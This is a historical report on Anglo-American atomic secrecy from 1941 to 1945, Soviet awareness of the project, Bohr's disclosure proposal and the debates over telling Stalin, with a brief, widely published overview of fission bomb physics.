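# Atomic secrecy, Soviet espionage and the failure of international control, 1941–1949

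## The three allies, the bomb and the United Nations

The United States and Britain, with Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs between 1941 and 1945 and did not tell the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany. Soviet intelligence found out anyway, and when President Harry Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Joseph Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Stalin already knew about the project. For the next four years only the United States had atomic bombs. In 1946 a United Nations commission tried to agree on international control, meaning binding international rules for atomic weapons, materials and plants, or international ownership of them. It failed, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) is among the works that have since looked to these years for lessons about governing artificial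 intelligence.

### How a fission bomb works

Just before Christmas 1938, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when struck by neutrons, the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus. Physicists soon named the process fission. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass turns into energy. Each fission also releases more neutrons, usually two according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history (Gosling 2010). If both split other nuclei, the number of fissions doubles with each generation, in what is called a chain reaction. About eighty doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb they take roughly a millionth of a second.

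A chain reaction keeps going only if there is enough material in one place. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything, and the reaction dies out. The smallest amount that keeps it going is the critical mass. A bomb therefore holds its material in a subcritical form until detonation, then forces it past the critical point faster than the growing heat can blow it apart.

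Very few materials can sustain the reaction a bomb needs. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction, and only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, which can. The other usable material is plutonium, which has to be manufactured. Uranium-235 and plutonium are the fissile materials discussed in this report, and there were two routes to obtaining them.

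Enrichment means separating the uranium-235 from the rest. The two isotopes are chemically identical and differ by three neutrons in a nucleus of more than 230 particles, so they can be separated only by that small difference in weight. One method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. Gosling reports that a single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram this way. Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas against a porous barrier that lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily, then repeats the step through a long chain of stages. The barrier has to resist corrosion and contain millions of submicroscopic holes, and it was so hard to make that the method was given lower priority for a time in 1942.

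The plutonium route starts from the common isotope, uranium-238. In a reactor, which contemporaries called a pile, a controlled chain reaction in natural uranium supplies a steady flow of neutrons. Some uranium-238 nuclei absorb a neutron and decay in two steps into plutonium-239. Because plutonium is a different element, ordinary chemistry can separate it from the uranium. By May 1941 Glenn Seaborg at Berkeley had shown that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235.

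The simple way to set off an atomic bomb is to fire one piece of fissile material into another, as in a gun. The Department of Energy's *Early Bomb Design* describes how designers in 1943 still hoped to do this with plutonium, at speeds of around 3,000 feet per second, if they could purify the metal well enough. But plutonium from a reactor also contains the isotope plutonium-240, which constantly releases neutrons on its own. The Arms Control Association explains that a gun brings the pieces together in milliseconds, slowly enough for a stray neutron to start the reaction too early and spoil most of the explosion. Uranium-235 did not have this problem. Implosion solved it for plutonium by setting off ordinary explosives around a core all at once, squeezing it into a denser mass within microseconds. The Department of Energy's *Implosion Design* attributes the difficulty of this method to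 the great precision that the explosives required. The bombs used in the Trinity test of July 1945 and at Nagasaki were both implosion bombs with about six kilograms of plutonium each, while the Hiroshima bomb was a uranium gun.

### Plants and ore

The principle of the bomb was never much of a secret. Zaidi and Dafoe note that scientists around the world knew by the outbreak of war that a bomb was possible in theory, but almost nobody had the industry to build one. In November 1941 a committee under the Chicago physicist Arthur Compton estimated that isotope separation in sufficient quantity would cost between $50 million and $100 million. By the end of 1945 Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where most of the enrichment took place, had cost $1,188 million, nearly twelve times the upper figure. The plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State had cost another $390 million, and Los Alamos, the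 New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed and assembled the weapons, had cost $74 million. These figures come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Of a total of about two billion dollars, the two production sites accounted for nearly four-fifths and the design laboratory for less than 4 per cent.

Money is a crude measure of difficulty, and Los Alamos's budget does not reflect how hard the implosion problem was. The proportions of spending still matter for judging what a spy could steal, because a drawing of a bomb saves design work but does not remove the need to build a diffusion plant.

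The United States had the largest bomb programme in the world but depended on foreign mines for most of its uranium. In 1942 the Americans were lucky that 1,200 tons of rich ore from the Belgian Congo were already in storage on Staten Island in New York. More came from Canada and from the Colorado Plateau, which Gosling calls the only American source. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the plateau yielded 14 per cent of all the uranium the project acquired.

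### Three programmes and the people who ran them

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, wrote a memorandum on how a uranium bomb might work, and the British government set up a group code-named the MAUD Committee to investigate. In July 1941 the committee reported that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. By Andrew Brown's account, this made Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb. The programme was code-named Tube Alloys. Britain could not spare the resources to build the plants during the war, and after bitter haggling over terms its scientists joined the American effort as junior partners. Winston Churchill, prime minister until July 1945, guarded that partnership closely.

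American work had begun in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned about German research, but it was tiny in scale, with a first government outlay of $6,000. Two science administrators sped it up: Vannevar Bush, who directed the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, and his close colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard. On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British findings to President Franklin Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible but to come back before building anything. The Army took over in 1942 and named it the Manhattan Project. Zaidi and Dafoe date the project from October 1941, which is reasonable if the president's go-ahead counts as the start. General Leslie Groves commanded the project, and Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, ran Los Alamos.

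Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, ranked above them and was one of the few members of the government who had followed the project from the start. When Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, his successor, Truman, knew nothing of substance about the bomb. James Byrnes told him first, according to a U.S. Army study of the decision to use it (1957). Stimson gave Truman a full briefing on 25 April. Byrnes, a former senator, then served as Truman's personal representative on the Interim Committee, a small group that advised on the bomb's use and on postwar policy. He became Secretary of State that July.

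The Soviet programme was by far the smallest of the three during the war. Igor Kurchatov, a physicist from Leningrad, became head of a new laboratory in Moscow in 1943, but Stalin gave the work the resources of a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, had political charge of it until August 1945, when Stalin handed it to Lavrentiy Beria, the long-time head of the political police. By then Beria's agents had been supplying Moscow with atomic intelligence for years. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Stalin first learned of the British research in September 1941, before Bush had briefed Roosevelt on it.

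Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had brought the news of fission to America in January 1939, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and spent some time at Los Alamos. He came to believe that the allies should approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was finished, and he put this to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944.

### What the allies owed one another

Whether the secrecy broke a promise depends on which ally and which document. Britain and the Soviet Union were formal allies under a treaty that Molotov and the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, signed in London on 26 May 1942. The Foreign Office's *Treaty for an Alliance in the War Against Hitlerite Germany* (1942) commits the two governments to give each other "military and other assistance and support of all kinds" and not to join any coalition directed against the other. It has no clause about weapons research.

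The United States signed no such treaty. It sent aid under Lend-Lease, its programme for supplying countries fighting the Axis. An agreement of 11 June 1942 covered "defense information" as well as goods, but it committed neither government to much. Article I, in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Lend-Lease Agreement* (1942), limited American aid to whatever the president chose to authorize. The Soviet side promised such information "as it may be in a position to supply".

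A less familiar agreement between Britain and the Soviet Union complicates the British case. In August 1942 Churchill had to tell Stalin that there would be no landing in western Europe that year, and he offered an exchange of technical information to soften the news. *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War* (Turchetti, 2020) traces how this offer led to an exchange of notes in September, in which the two governments promised to give each other, on request, all information about weapons that they were using against the common enemy or might use in future. Either side could refuse a request but had to give a reason.

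On a plain reading, Britain's promise to share weapons information with the Soviet Union covered the atomic bomb, although British officials had mainly radar in mind. The physicist Wilfrid Mann, who was working on atomic negotiations in Washington, saw the problem and asked whether the promise extended to weapons not yet developed. London told him to volunteer nothing. The problem became acute in August 1943, when Britain promised the United States in the Quebec Agreement not to pass atomic information to anyone else without American consent. If Moscow now asked about atomic energy, Britain would have to give a reason for refusing, and the true reason was a secret agreement with the Americans. Oliver Lyttelton, the minister responsible, wanted to replace the Anglo-Soviet notes with a three-power agreement that would let a government refuse without explaining itself. An American diplomat,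 Elbridge Durbrow, worked out the proposal's purpose, and by March 1944 it had failed. London then let the Anglo-Soviet arrangement fall into disuse, and in July the Chiefs of Staff instructed their mission in Moscow not to refer to it.

Britain therefore owed the Soviet Union an answer to a question, but nothing more. The United States had no such obligation because it had no technical exchange agreement with the Soviets. Averell Harriman, Roosevelt's envoy and later ambassador in Moscow, had pushed for one from November 1941, but Stimson's department and Army intelligence resisted, and a quarrel over synthetic rubber ended the effort. American officials had turned down a Soviet offer to trade manufacturing processes early in 1942, then went to Moscow in December to ask for them and came home without an agreement. Both countries still shared ordinary military technology with the Soviets,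 if grudgingly, so atomic secrecy was an exception. Turchetti cites a British count by which the Americans had released details of 246 items to the Soviets by the end of 1944, against 11 from Britain.

### The Security Council and the veto

The same three powers, with China and France, took the permanent seats on the Security Council of the United Nations, the body with authority to order sanctions or military action against a state that threatens the peace. Under the UN Charter of June 1945, the council had eleven members, six of them elected for two-year terms. Decisions needed seven votes, which had to include all five permanent members on anything other than procedure. Any permanent member could therefore veto a non-procedural decision by voting against it. A country that was party to a dispute had to abstain when the council voted on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it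 voted on enforcement, so a permanent member could veto action against itself. In January 1946 the General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), made up of the eleven council members and Canada, to propose a system of control. The commission reported to the Security Council. If punishment for breaking an atomic agreement had to go through the council too, the countries most able to build bombs could not be punished without their own consent.

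### Chronology

The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, misdates it to 23 September, the day Truman announced it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1941 | The MAUD Committee reports that a uranium bomb is feasible. |
| September 1941 | Soviet intelligence learns of the British work. |
| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt tells Bush to press ahead with research, short of production. |
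| 26 May 1942 | Britain and the Soviet Union sign their treaty of alliance. |
| 1943 | Kurchatov takes charge of the Soviet atomic laboratory. |
| 19 August 1943 | Roosevelt and Churchill sign the Quebec Agreement on atomic collaboration. |
| September 1944 | Roosevelt and Churchill, meeting at Hyde Park, reject Bohr's proposal. |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test. |
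| 24 July 1945 | Truman mentions a new weapon to Stalin at Potsdam. |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. |
| January 1946 | The UN General Assembly creates the UNAEC. |
| 14 and 19 June 1946 | The United States and then the Soviet Union present rival control plans to the UNAEC. |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. |

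## How the project was hidden from the Soviet Union, and the argument over telling it

### Journals, badges and censors

Physicists began keeping fission research secret before any government told them to. Weart, a historian of physics, traces the first arguments for secrecy to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who by 1939 had focused on nuclear energy for more than five years. Szilard wanted his colleagues to stop publishing on chain reactions so that German scientists could not read the results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published in the spring of 1939, and the attempt collapsed.

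Efforts to withhold research went better a year later, when Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons and reluctantly agreed not to publish. Graphite could therefore be used in a reactor to slow neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235. In Germany, Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong, and German work on graphite stopped. In May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard whether to withhold a letter to the *Physical Review* about atomic energy from uranium-238. Turner thought it too speculative to do harm, but the idea led directly to plutonium. American physicists then set up a committee to decide which papers to hold back, and some papers stayed out of print until after the war. APS News (2024) describes an Army request to publish withheld research, which reached the *Physical Review* in April 1946.

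When the Army took over the project, it added compartmentalization, the rule that workers learned what they needed for their jobs and nothing more. Groves later counted more than 600,000 people who had worked on the project, excluding the factory workers who made its equipment, and put the peak at nearly 150,000. Historians more often put the peak at about 130,000. Nobody could have vetted that many people closely, so it mattered a great deal that most of them did not know what they were making.

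The rule put workers in danger. In 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè found Oak Ridge workers storing uranium solutions without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman to explain the danger. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer held regular meetings where the scientific staff discussed the whole problem, though Groves disliked these meetings. They helped the laboratory solve problems faster, but they also meant that a spy there could learn far more than a spy at Oak Ridge.

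Colonel John Lansdale supervised security and counterintelligence, according to the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (1965). Clearance depended on a background investigation, but Groves could overrule the investigators, as he did in July 1943 when he ordered Oppenheimer's clearance. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Groves told a 1954 hearing that his security officers had reported that they "could not and would not clear him". Groves had read the original interview reports himself because he thought security officers would miss the significance of much that was in them.

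Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, where residents handed in their letters unsealed and gave a post office box in Santa Fe as their address. In June 1943 the federal Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or any element on a list that included uranium and, as camouflage, several irrelevant elements. Compliance was voluntary and mostly good, although in March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* printed a story about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico.

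### Who knew in Washington

The War Department hid most of the two billion dollars under general headings in the Army budget. In February 1944 Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, told a few leaders of the House of Representatives what the money was for. They told a few senators in June, but the rest of Congress voted on the money without knowing its purpose. Truman, then a senator investigating war contracts, asked about the Hanford plant in 1943 but dropped the matter when Stimson asked him to. In another part of the Nuclear Museum interview, Groves recalls advising Stimson on how to stop a congressman from visiting Oak Ridge and exposing it.

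Roosevelt also kept the secret from the State Department. Cordell Hull, his Secretary of State until late 1944, later concluded that the president had expected somebody there to leak it. No diplomat therefore took part in decisions about how the bomb would affect relations with Moscow. The Secretary of War, who was in his late seventies, and two science administrators, Bush and Conant, considered the question instead. Bush was uneasy about this. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944), dated 23 September, he wrote that he and Conant were not the president's normal advisers on international relations, and that those who were should insist on being heard.

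### The Quebec Agreement and the hunt for uranium

*Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (Bernstein, 1975) shows that Roosevelt restricted the exchange of atomic research with Britain in December 1942, even at the risk of slowing the work. He did so partly because he believed that an Anglo-Soviet treaty obliged Britain to pass American secrets to Moscow. Bernstein calls this belief incorrect. He is right about the treaty of alliance, but the Anglo-Soviet notes of September 1942 gave Roosevelt some reason to worry.

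Churchill removed the worry in July 1943 by assuring Roosevelt that Britain would not tell the Soviets even that the research existed. On 19 August, at Quebec, the two men signed an agreement never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give third parties information about it without each other's consent. Britain also let the American president decide its share in any postwar industrial use. A joint committee in Washington supervised the arrangement.

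The clause on third parties gave each government a veto over telling the Soviet Union about the project. In practice it restricted the Americans more, because Churchill was firmly against telling Stalin while some of Roosevelt's advisers were undecided. Bush and Conant had opposed a close atomic alliance with Britain partly because they expected it to damage relations with the Soviet Union and make international control impossible.

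The United States and Britain sought to withhold ore as well as information. On 13 June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to seek control of the uranium and thorium supplies outside their own territories. Thorium is a metal that a reactor can turn into another fissile isotope of uranium. They created the Combined Development Trust, which Groves chaired and whose bank account was outside the usual government audit. In September it contracted for 1,720 tons of uranium oxide from the Belgian Congo, the richest known source. At the end of 1945 Groves claimed that the partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium production.

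As Bernstein points out, an Anglo-American monopoly of ore would in effect bar the Soviet Union from the bomb, whatever its physicists knew. Groves thought that Soviet territory held only poor ore, which was one reason he forecast that the Soviets would need up to twenty years to build a bomb. But a share of existing production is a poor guide to how much ore a determined government can find. The Soviet Union mined deposits too low-grade to be worked commercially, and after the war it took large amounts of uranium from Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany.

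### Keeping German scientists and uranium out of Soviet hands

Groves sent a mission named Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how far the German bomb programme had got. In Strasbourg in November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The mission still continued, in order to keep German scientists and materials away from the Soviets and, to a lesser extent, the French.

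In April 1945 an Anglo-American team removed about 1,100 tons of uranium ore, most of it originally Belgian, from a works at Stassfurt, in territory the Soviets were due to occupy. Other Alsos teams went into south-west Germany ahead of French troops to seize the laboratory equipment and the leading scientists, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn. The British held ten of them in a country house near Cambridge until January 1946.

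The uranium works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, lay too deep in the future Soviet zone for a ground raid. At Groves's request, some 600 American bombers attacked it on 15 March 1945. American aircraft also bombed the German army headquarters at Zossen that day to keep the Germans and the Soviets from guessing why Oranienburg mattered. Germany was weeks from defeat and could not have used the plant to make a bomb.

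The effort only partly succeeded. A Soviet team that included the physicist Yulii Khariton found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany that summer, and Khariton later recalled Kurchatov saying that the uranium had saved about a year. Nikolaus Riehl, who had run the uranium work for the company that owned Oranienburg, went to the Soviet Union and worked on uranium metal there.

### Germany or the Soviet Union?

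Groves told the 1954 hearing that within about two weeks of taking charge in September 1942, he had no doubt that the Soviet Union was an enemy, and that he ran the project on that basis. He said this at the height of the Cold War, to a board examining a scientist's loyalty, when early suspicion of Moscow did him credit. His other accounts put less emphasis on the Soviets. In his 1962 memoir, his first aim was to keep the project secret from the Germans, followed by achieving surprise when the bomb was first used, and then keeping the project secret from the Soviets. He later described the Soviet Union as a future enemy and said that the main purpose of the secrecy had been to surprise Japan.

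The wartime papers provide evidence independent of Groves's memory. Bernstein argues that Roosevelt aimed the security system at both countries from the beginning, in October 1941, but two of the five items he cites are Groves's later statements, which cannot be evidence for a period before Groves joined. Much firmer evidence begins in December 1942 with the cut in exchanges with Britain, followed by Churchill's assurance and the Quebec Agreement. In September 1943 Stimson told Roosevelt that spies were already sending information about the work to Moscow.

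By 1945 the secrecy was aimed mainly at the Soviet Union, apart from the need to surprise Japan. Once Alsos had found that there was no German bomb, keeping the project secret from Germany protected very little. In April 1945 Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, gave two reasons for the bomb: to win the war sooner, and to make the country's future "much safer" if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. Only the Soviet Union was likely to challenge that lead. Germany was the reason the secrecy began, but the Soviet Union had been a second target since the end of 1942 at the latest.

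### What the silence gave away

Secrecy on this scale left gaps in the scientific literature that a specialist could notice. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without being struck by a neutron. They announced it in the *Physical Review* and expected a response. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals in a library at Voronezh. Nobody had taken up the discovery, and the well-known fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research.

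Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short anniversary article on Flerov, reports that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943 after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. JF Ptak Science Books, citing a book by the American physicist Herbert York, reports that Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov's, thought the lack of any American response was one of the things that convinced the Soviets. Flerov's letter did not reveal the project to Moscow, since Soviet agents had reported the British work months earlier. But it added evidence that did not depend on trusting a spy, because it came from a physicist who knew what the journals should have contained.

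Soviet buyers also tested the secret by trying to buy uranium in the United States. On 1 February 1943 the Soviet purchasing commission in Washington asked a New York chemical broker for 220 pounds of uranium oxide, 220 pounds of uranium nitrate and 25 pounds of uranium metal. The broker's account is in the House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Hearings Regarding Shipment of Atomic Material to the Soviet Union* (1950). The commission said the compounds were for military medicine and the metal was for hardening gun barrels. An American regulation issued six days earlier banned the use of uranium in glass and pottery but did not mention exports. Lend-Lease officials approved the sale of the compounds, and on 23 March a Denver company sent 420 pounds of them to a Soviet colonel at an air base in Montana.

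By then the commission was asking for several tons. The Manhattan Project had tried to stop the first order but gave up when it learned that the sale was complete. Groves then shut off American supplies. The broker found another 1,000 pounds in Canada, and that sale also went through. In August the commission asked for ten to fifteen tons, but the Canadian supplier replied that it could no longer quote a price.

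Moscow could learn something from these orders whether or not they were filled. The committee's investigator listed several possible motives for them besides building a bomb. A refusal to sell would indicate that uranium was probably strategic, and a lack of uranium for export would indicate that the American project was probably large. Groves therefore had no good reply, since a sale would give the Soviets material and a refusal would give them information. One witness recalled that uranium came near the end of lists of thirty or forty unimportant chemicals, where he supposed a busy official might approve it without checking.

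The shipments had little practical value as material. The compounds contained roughly 420 kilograms of natural uranium, including about three kilograms of uranium-235. The MAUD Committee had thought a bomb would need ten kilograms of uranium-235, and a reactor takes tens of tons of natural uranium. The shipments became a scandal in December 1949, three months after Truman announced the Soviet test, when a former Army major, George Racey Jordan, claimed that Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins had arranged atomic shipments. The congressional committee's investigator testified that Hopkins's name had never come up in his inquiry. *Time* noted that Jordan's story concerned 1944, while the licences dated from the spring of 1943.

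### Bohr's proposal

By the spring of 1944, the Soviets had shown an interest in uranium and Roosevelt knew that they were spying. Niels Bohr's case against keeping silent did not depend on the spying. He thought that the basic physics was common knowledge and that Soviet scientists were good enough to build a bomb on their own, so secrecy could only delay them. He expected that if the United States and Britain said nothing until they had used the weapon, Stalin would conclude that his allies had prepared it against him as well, and an arms race would follow. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, Bohr warned that "any temporary advantage, however great," might end as a permanent danger to everyone.

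Bohr wanted the American and British governments to tell Stalin about the project before the bomb was ready, while the three countries were still fighting a common enemy. They would disclose that the project existed but would not hand over designs. They would also invite the Soviet Union to discuss control before anyone could use the bomb as a threat. Control would require more openness about laboratories and industry than any great power had ever accepted, and Bohr thought an early approach was the best way to find out whether Stalin would consider it. He also hoped that scientists' old friendships across borders would help. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza had recently written to invite him to Moscow, which Bohr took as a hint that the Soviets suspected something. He showed the letter to British intelligence and politely declined the invitation.

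The proposal's weak point was that Stalin could thank his allies for telling him, promise nothing and speed up his own programme. Bohr answered that the Western governments would lose little by trying, since they would have given away no technical information. His argument is persuasive if Stalin already knew about the project or would soon find out, but less so if he did not, because news that the Americans expected to succeed would have been valuable in itself.

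Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt who had heard of the project independently, took Bohr's ideas to the president. By Frankfurter's account, Roosevelt said the problem "worried him to death", and he authorized a message to London that he was eager to explore safeguards. Bohr carried it to Britain and saw Churchill on 16 May. The meeting lasted about half an hour, and Churchill spent much of it arguing with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. Bohr asked if he could write to Churchill, who replied that he would be honoured, as long as the letter was not about politics.

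Roosevelt was far more agreeable. On 26 August he listened to Bohr at the White House and seemed to accept his argument, and Bohr left believing he had changed American policy.

### The Hyde Park agreement

Three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State, and initialled an aide-mémoire, a short record of their agreement. The text is in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). They rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the project as a step towards international control, and agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". They also agreed to continue full Anglo-American collaboration after the war, for both military and commercial purposes. Finally, they called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and for steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

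Bohr had proposed that governments approach Stalin, but Churchill and Roosevelt treated him as someone who might do so himself. Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined. The Americans who knew Bohr's work were less worried. In the memorandum of 23 September in Atomic Archive, Bush noted that he and Groves thought there was little risk of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret parts of the project.

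Roosevelt's circle may have misunderstood Bohr's proposal. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, summarized it at second hand as immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a postwar peace that Britain and America would keep by controlling the bomb. Bohr had argued against such an Anglo-American monopoly.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt changed his mind. Some believe he was sincere with Bohr in August and that Churchill won him over in September. Bernstein thinks Roosevelt was pleasantly deceiving his visitors, as he often did, and points out that he did nothing to carry out Bohr's programme and discussed it with no adviser. Bush's record supports this reading. In September Roosevelt told Bush that Frankfurter had come to him and that he had claimed not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. Frankfurter gave an incompatible account in a letter written six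 days after the president's death, so Roosevelt misled Bush, Frankfurter or both.

Roosevelt's later remarks were less settled than the aide-mémoire. In March 1945 he told the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, that the time had come to tell the Soviets how far the work had gone. A few days later he agreed with Stimson that he would have to choose between continued secrecy and international control, but he died without choosing. Bernstein is surely right that Roosevelt excluded the Soviets at every point, but it is harder to say whether he had decided to keep doing so.

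Roosevelt did not show the aide-mémoire to any of his advisers, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. He also kept no minutes of the talks, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Hyde Park visit. Because the document used the British code name Tube Alloys, a clerk misfiled the American copy. Stimson had to ask London for the text in the summer of 1945, and Churchill sent him a photograph of it with a trusted officer (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*). Until late June, therefore, the officials advising Truman on whether to tell Stalin had not read what Roosevelt had agreed on the subject.

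### Bush and Conant's memorandum

Bush learned roughly what had been discussed at Hyde Park on 22 September, when Roosevelt spoke of sharing everything with Britain after the war. Cherwell was in the room, so Bush could not object. He explained his alarm to Stimson on 25 September, and Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), dated the same day, records the conversation. Roosevelt seemed to think that the two countries could keep the bomb to themselves and use it to control the peace of the world. Bush expected this to push the Soviets into an extraordinary secret effort of their own, and perhaps to lead to a clash in about twenty years. Stimson doubted that anyone could hold the president's attention long enough to change his mind, but he asked for a paper.

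Bush and Conant delivered their paper on 30 September. They predicted that a bomb equal to between 1,000 and 10,000 tons of high explosive would be ready by August 1945, and warned that a far more powerful hydrogen bomb might follow. They wrote that any country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years, and that a monopoly of ore would not protect the lead for long because hydrogen is available to everyone. They proposed to publish everything except manufacturing and military details once the first bomb had been demonstrated, and to give an international body the right to inspect laboratories and factories in every country. Burr (2005) notes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* that the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg see the paper as an attempt to dispel senior officials' belief that a monopoly could last.

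Their estimate was close. The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after Trinity, although espionage had helped. Bush and Conant were more cautious than Bohr about disclosure. They wanted openness after the bomb had been shown to work, while Bohr wanted an approach to Stalin before that. In October Bush suggested starting with international control of biological weapons, partly to learn what might work for the atomic bomb without revealing the bomb project.

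### The case for saying nothing

Stimson accepted much of this but still wanted to wait. On 31 December 1944 he told Roosevelt that he knew the Soviets were spying and had no illusions about keeping the secret permanently, but thought it essential not to confide in them "until we were sure to get a real quid pro quo from our frankness". Roosevelt said he thought he agreed. The United States could disclose the project only once, and if it did so without asking for anything, it would have nothing to offer later in return for inspection or concessions in Europe. This argument does not depend on hostility to the Soviet Union. American officials had also found the Soviets reluctant to share their own technical information.

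A formal announcement would also naturally lead Stalin to ask to join the project, and refusing him then might do more damage than silence. Bernstein suspects that Roosevelt and Stimson had this in mind, although he found no direct evidence. He adds that as long as the project was officially secret, the Soviets could not complain about it without admitting that they had spied. American leaders could therefore avoid discussing the project with Stalin even if they knew he was aware of it.

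There were also practical objections to telling the Soviet Union. Until July 1945 nobody had tested a bomb, and an announcement followed by a failure would have looked ridiculous or dishonest. The Soviet Union was not at war with Japan until 8 August, so a leak through Moscow could in principle have deprived the Americans of surprise. The Quebec Agreement required British consent, which Churchill would not readily have given. Truman would also have had to explain to Congress why he had reversed Roosevelt's policy and told a foreign power about a two-billion-dollar weapon that Congress had funded without being told.

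Soviet spying weakened only some of these arguments. Stalin already knew about the project, so silence could not hide it from him, and news of it had lost most of its value as something to trade. But production methods, plant designs and a share in future control were still worth bargaining over, and there was still the problem of how to answer if Stalin asked for a partnership. The argument against waiting was that the bomb would soon be used, and telling Stalin after that could not count as confiding in an ally.

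### The Interim Committee changes its mind

On 31 May 1945 the Interim Committee debated whether to tell the Soviet Union about the project, with its panel of four scientific advisers present. Oppenheimer suggested telling the Soviets about it in general terms and expressing hope that they would cooperate. Marshall went further and asked whether to invite two prominent Soviet scientists to the test. He was confident that the Soviets would not pass anything to Japan. Byrnes objected that even general information would lead Stalin to ask for a partnership, particularly since the Americans had promised cooperation to the British. Bush replied that not even the British had blueprints of the plants. The committee nevertheless sided with Byrnes and agreed to push ahead with production and research while trying to improve relations with the Soviet Union.

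This choice depended heavily on how long the American lead would last, and the committee heard very different guesses. On 1 June Walter Carpenter of DuPont, which had built Hanford, thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant. Another executive estimated ten years for gaseous diffusion, or three if spies supplied the details. If Groves's estimate of twenty years had been right, the United States would have had time to wait and bargain, but the industrialists' figures implied that it had until about 1950.

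On 11 June, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, under the physicist James Franck, finished a report that argued against secrecy more bluntly than Bush and Conant had. The Franck Report argued that Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts since 1940, that no monopoly on ore would last, and that other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years. It predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb. It also warned that if the United States revealed the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan, the Soviets and even friendly countries would find it hard to trust an American proposal for control. The scientists recommended demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of observers from all the United Nations.

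This plan differed somewhat from Bohr's because it made the announcement to the whole world and centred on the demonstration. Groves later complained that the Chicago scientists had time on their hands once Hanford was running, and that they did not object to using the bomb until Germany had surrendered. His complaint about their motives does not affect their forecast of an arms race.

The committee's scientific panel rejected a demonstration on 16 June. It saw no technical display likely to end the war and no acceptable alternative to direct military use. But it accepted part of the Chicago argument on disclosure. The panel advised that, before using the bomb, the United States should tell the Soviet Union, France and China, as well as Britain, that it had made considerable progress, and invite their suggestions on how to cooperate.

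On 21 June the Interim Committee reversed its view of three weeks earlier and recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the bomb at Potsdam if a suitable opportunity arose. If Truman said nothing there and used the bomb a few weeks later, the concealment would be obvious. The committee advised him to say that the United States was working on the weapon and expected to use it against Japan. He could add that he hoped to discuss later how to make it an aid to peace. If Stalin pressed for details, Truman should reply that he was not yet ready to give them. This was a workable answer to the objection Byrnes had raised in May, but it left the timing and wording to Truman, who told Stalin much less than the committee had advised.

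## How Soviet intelligence got inside the project

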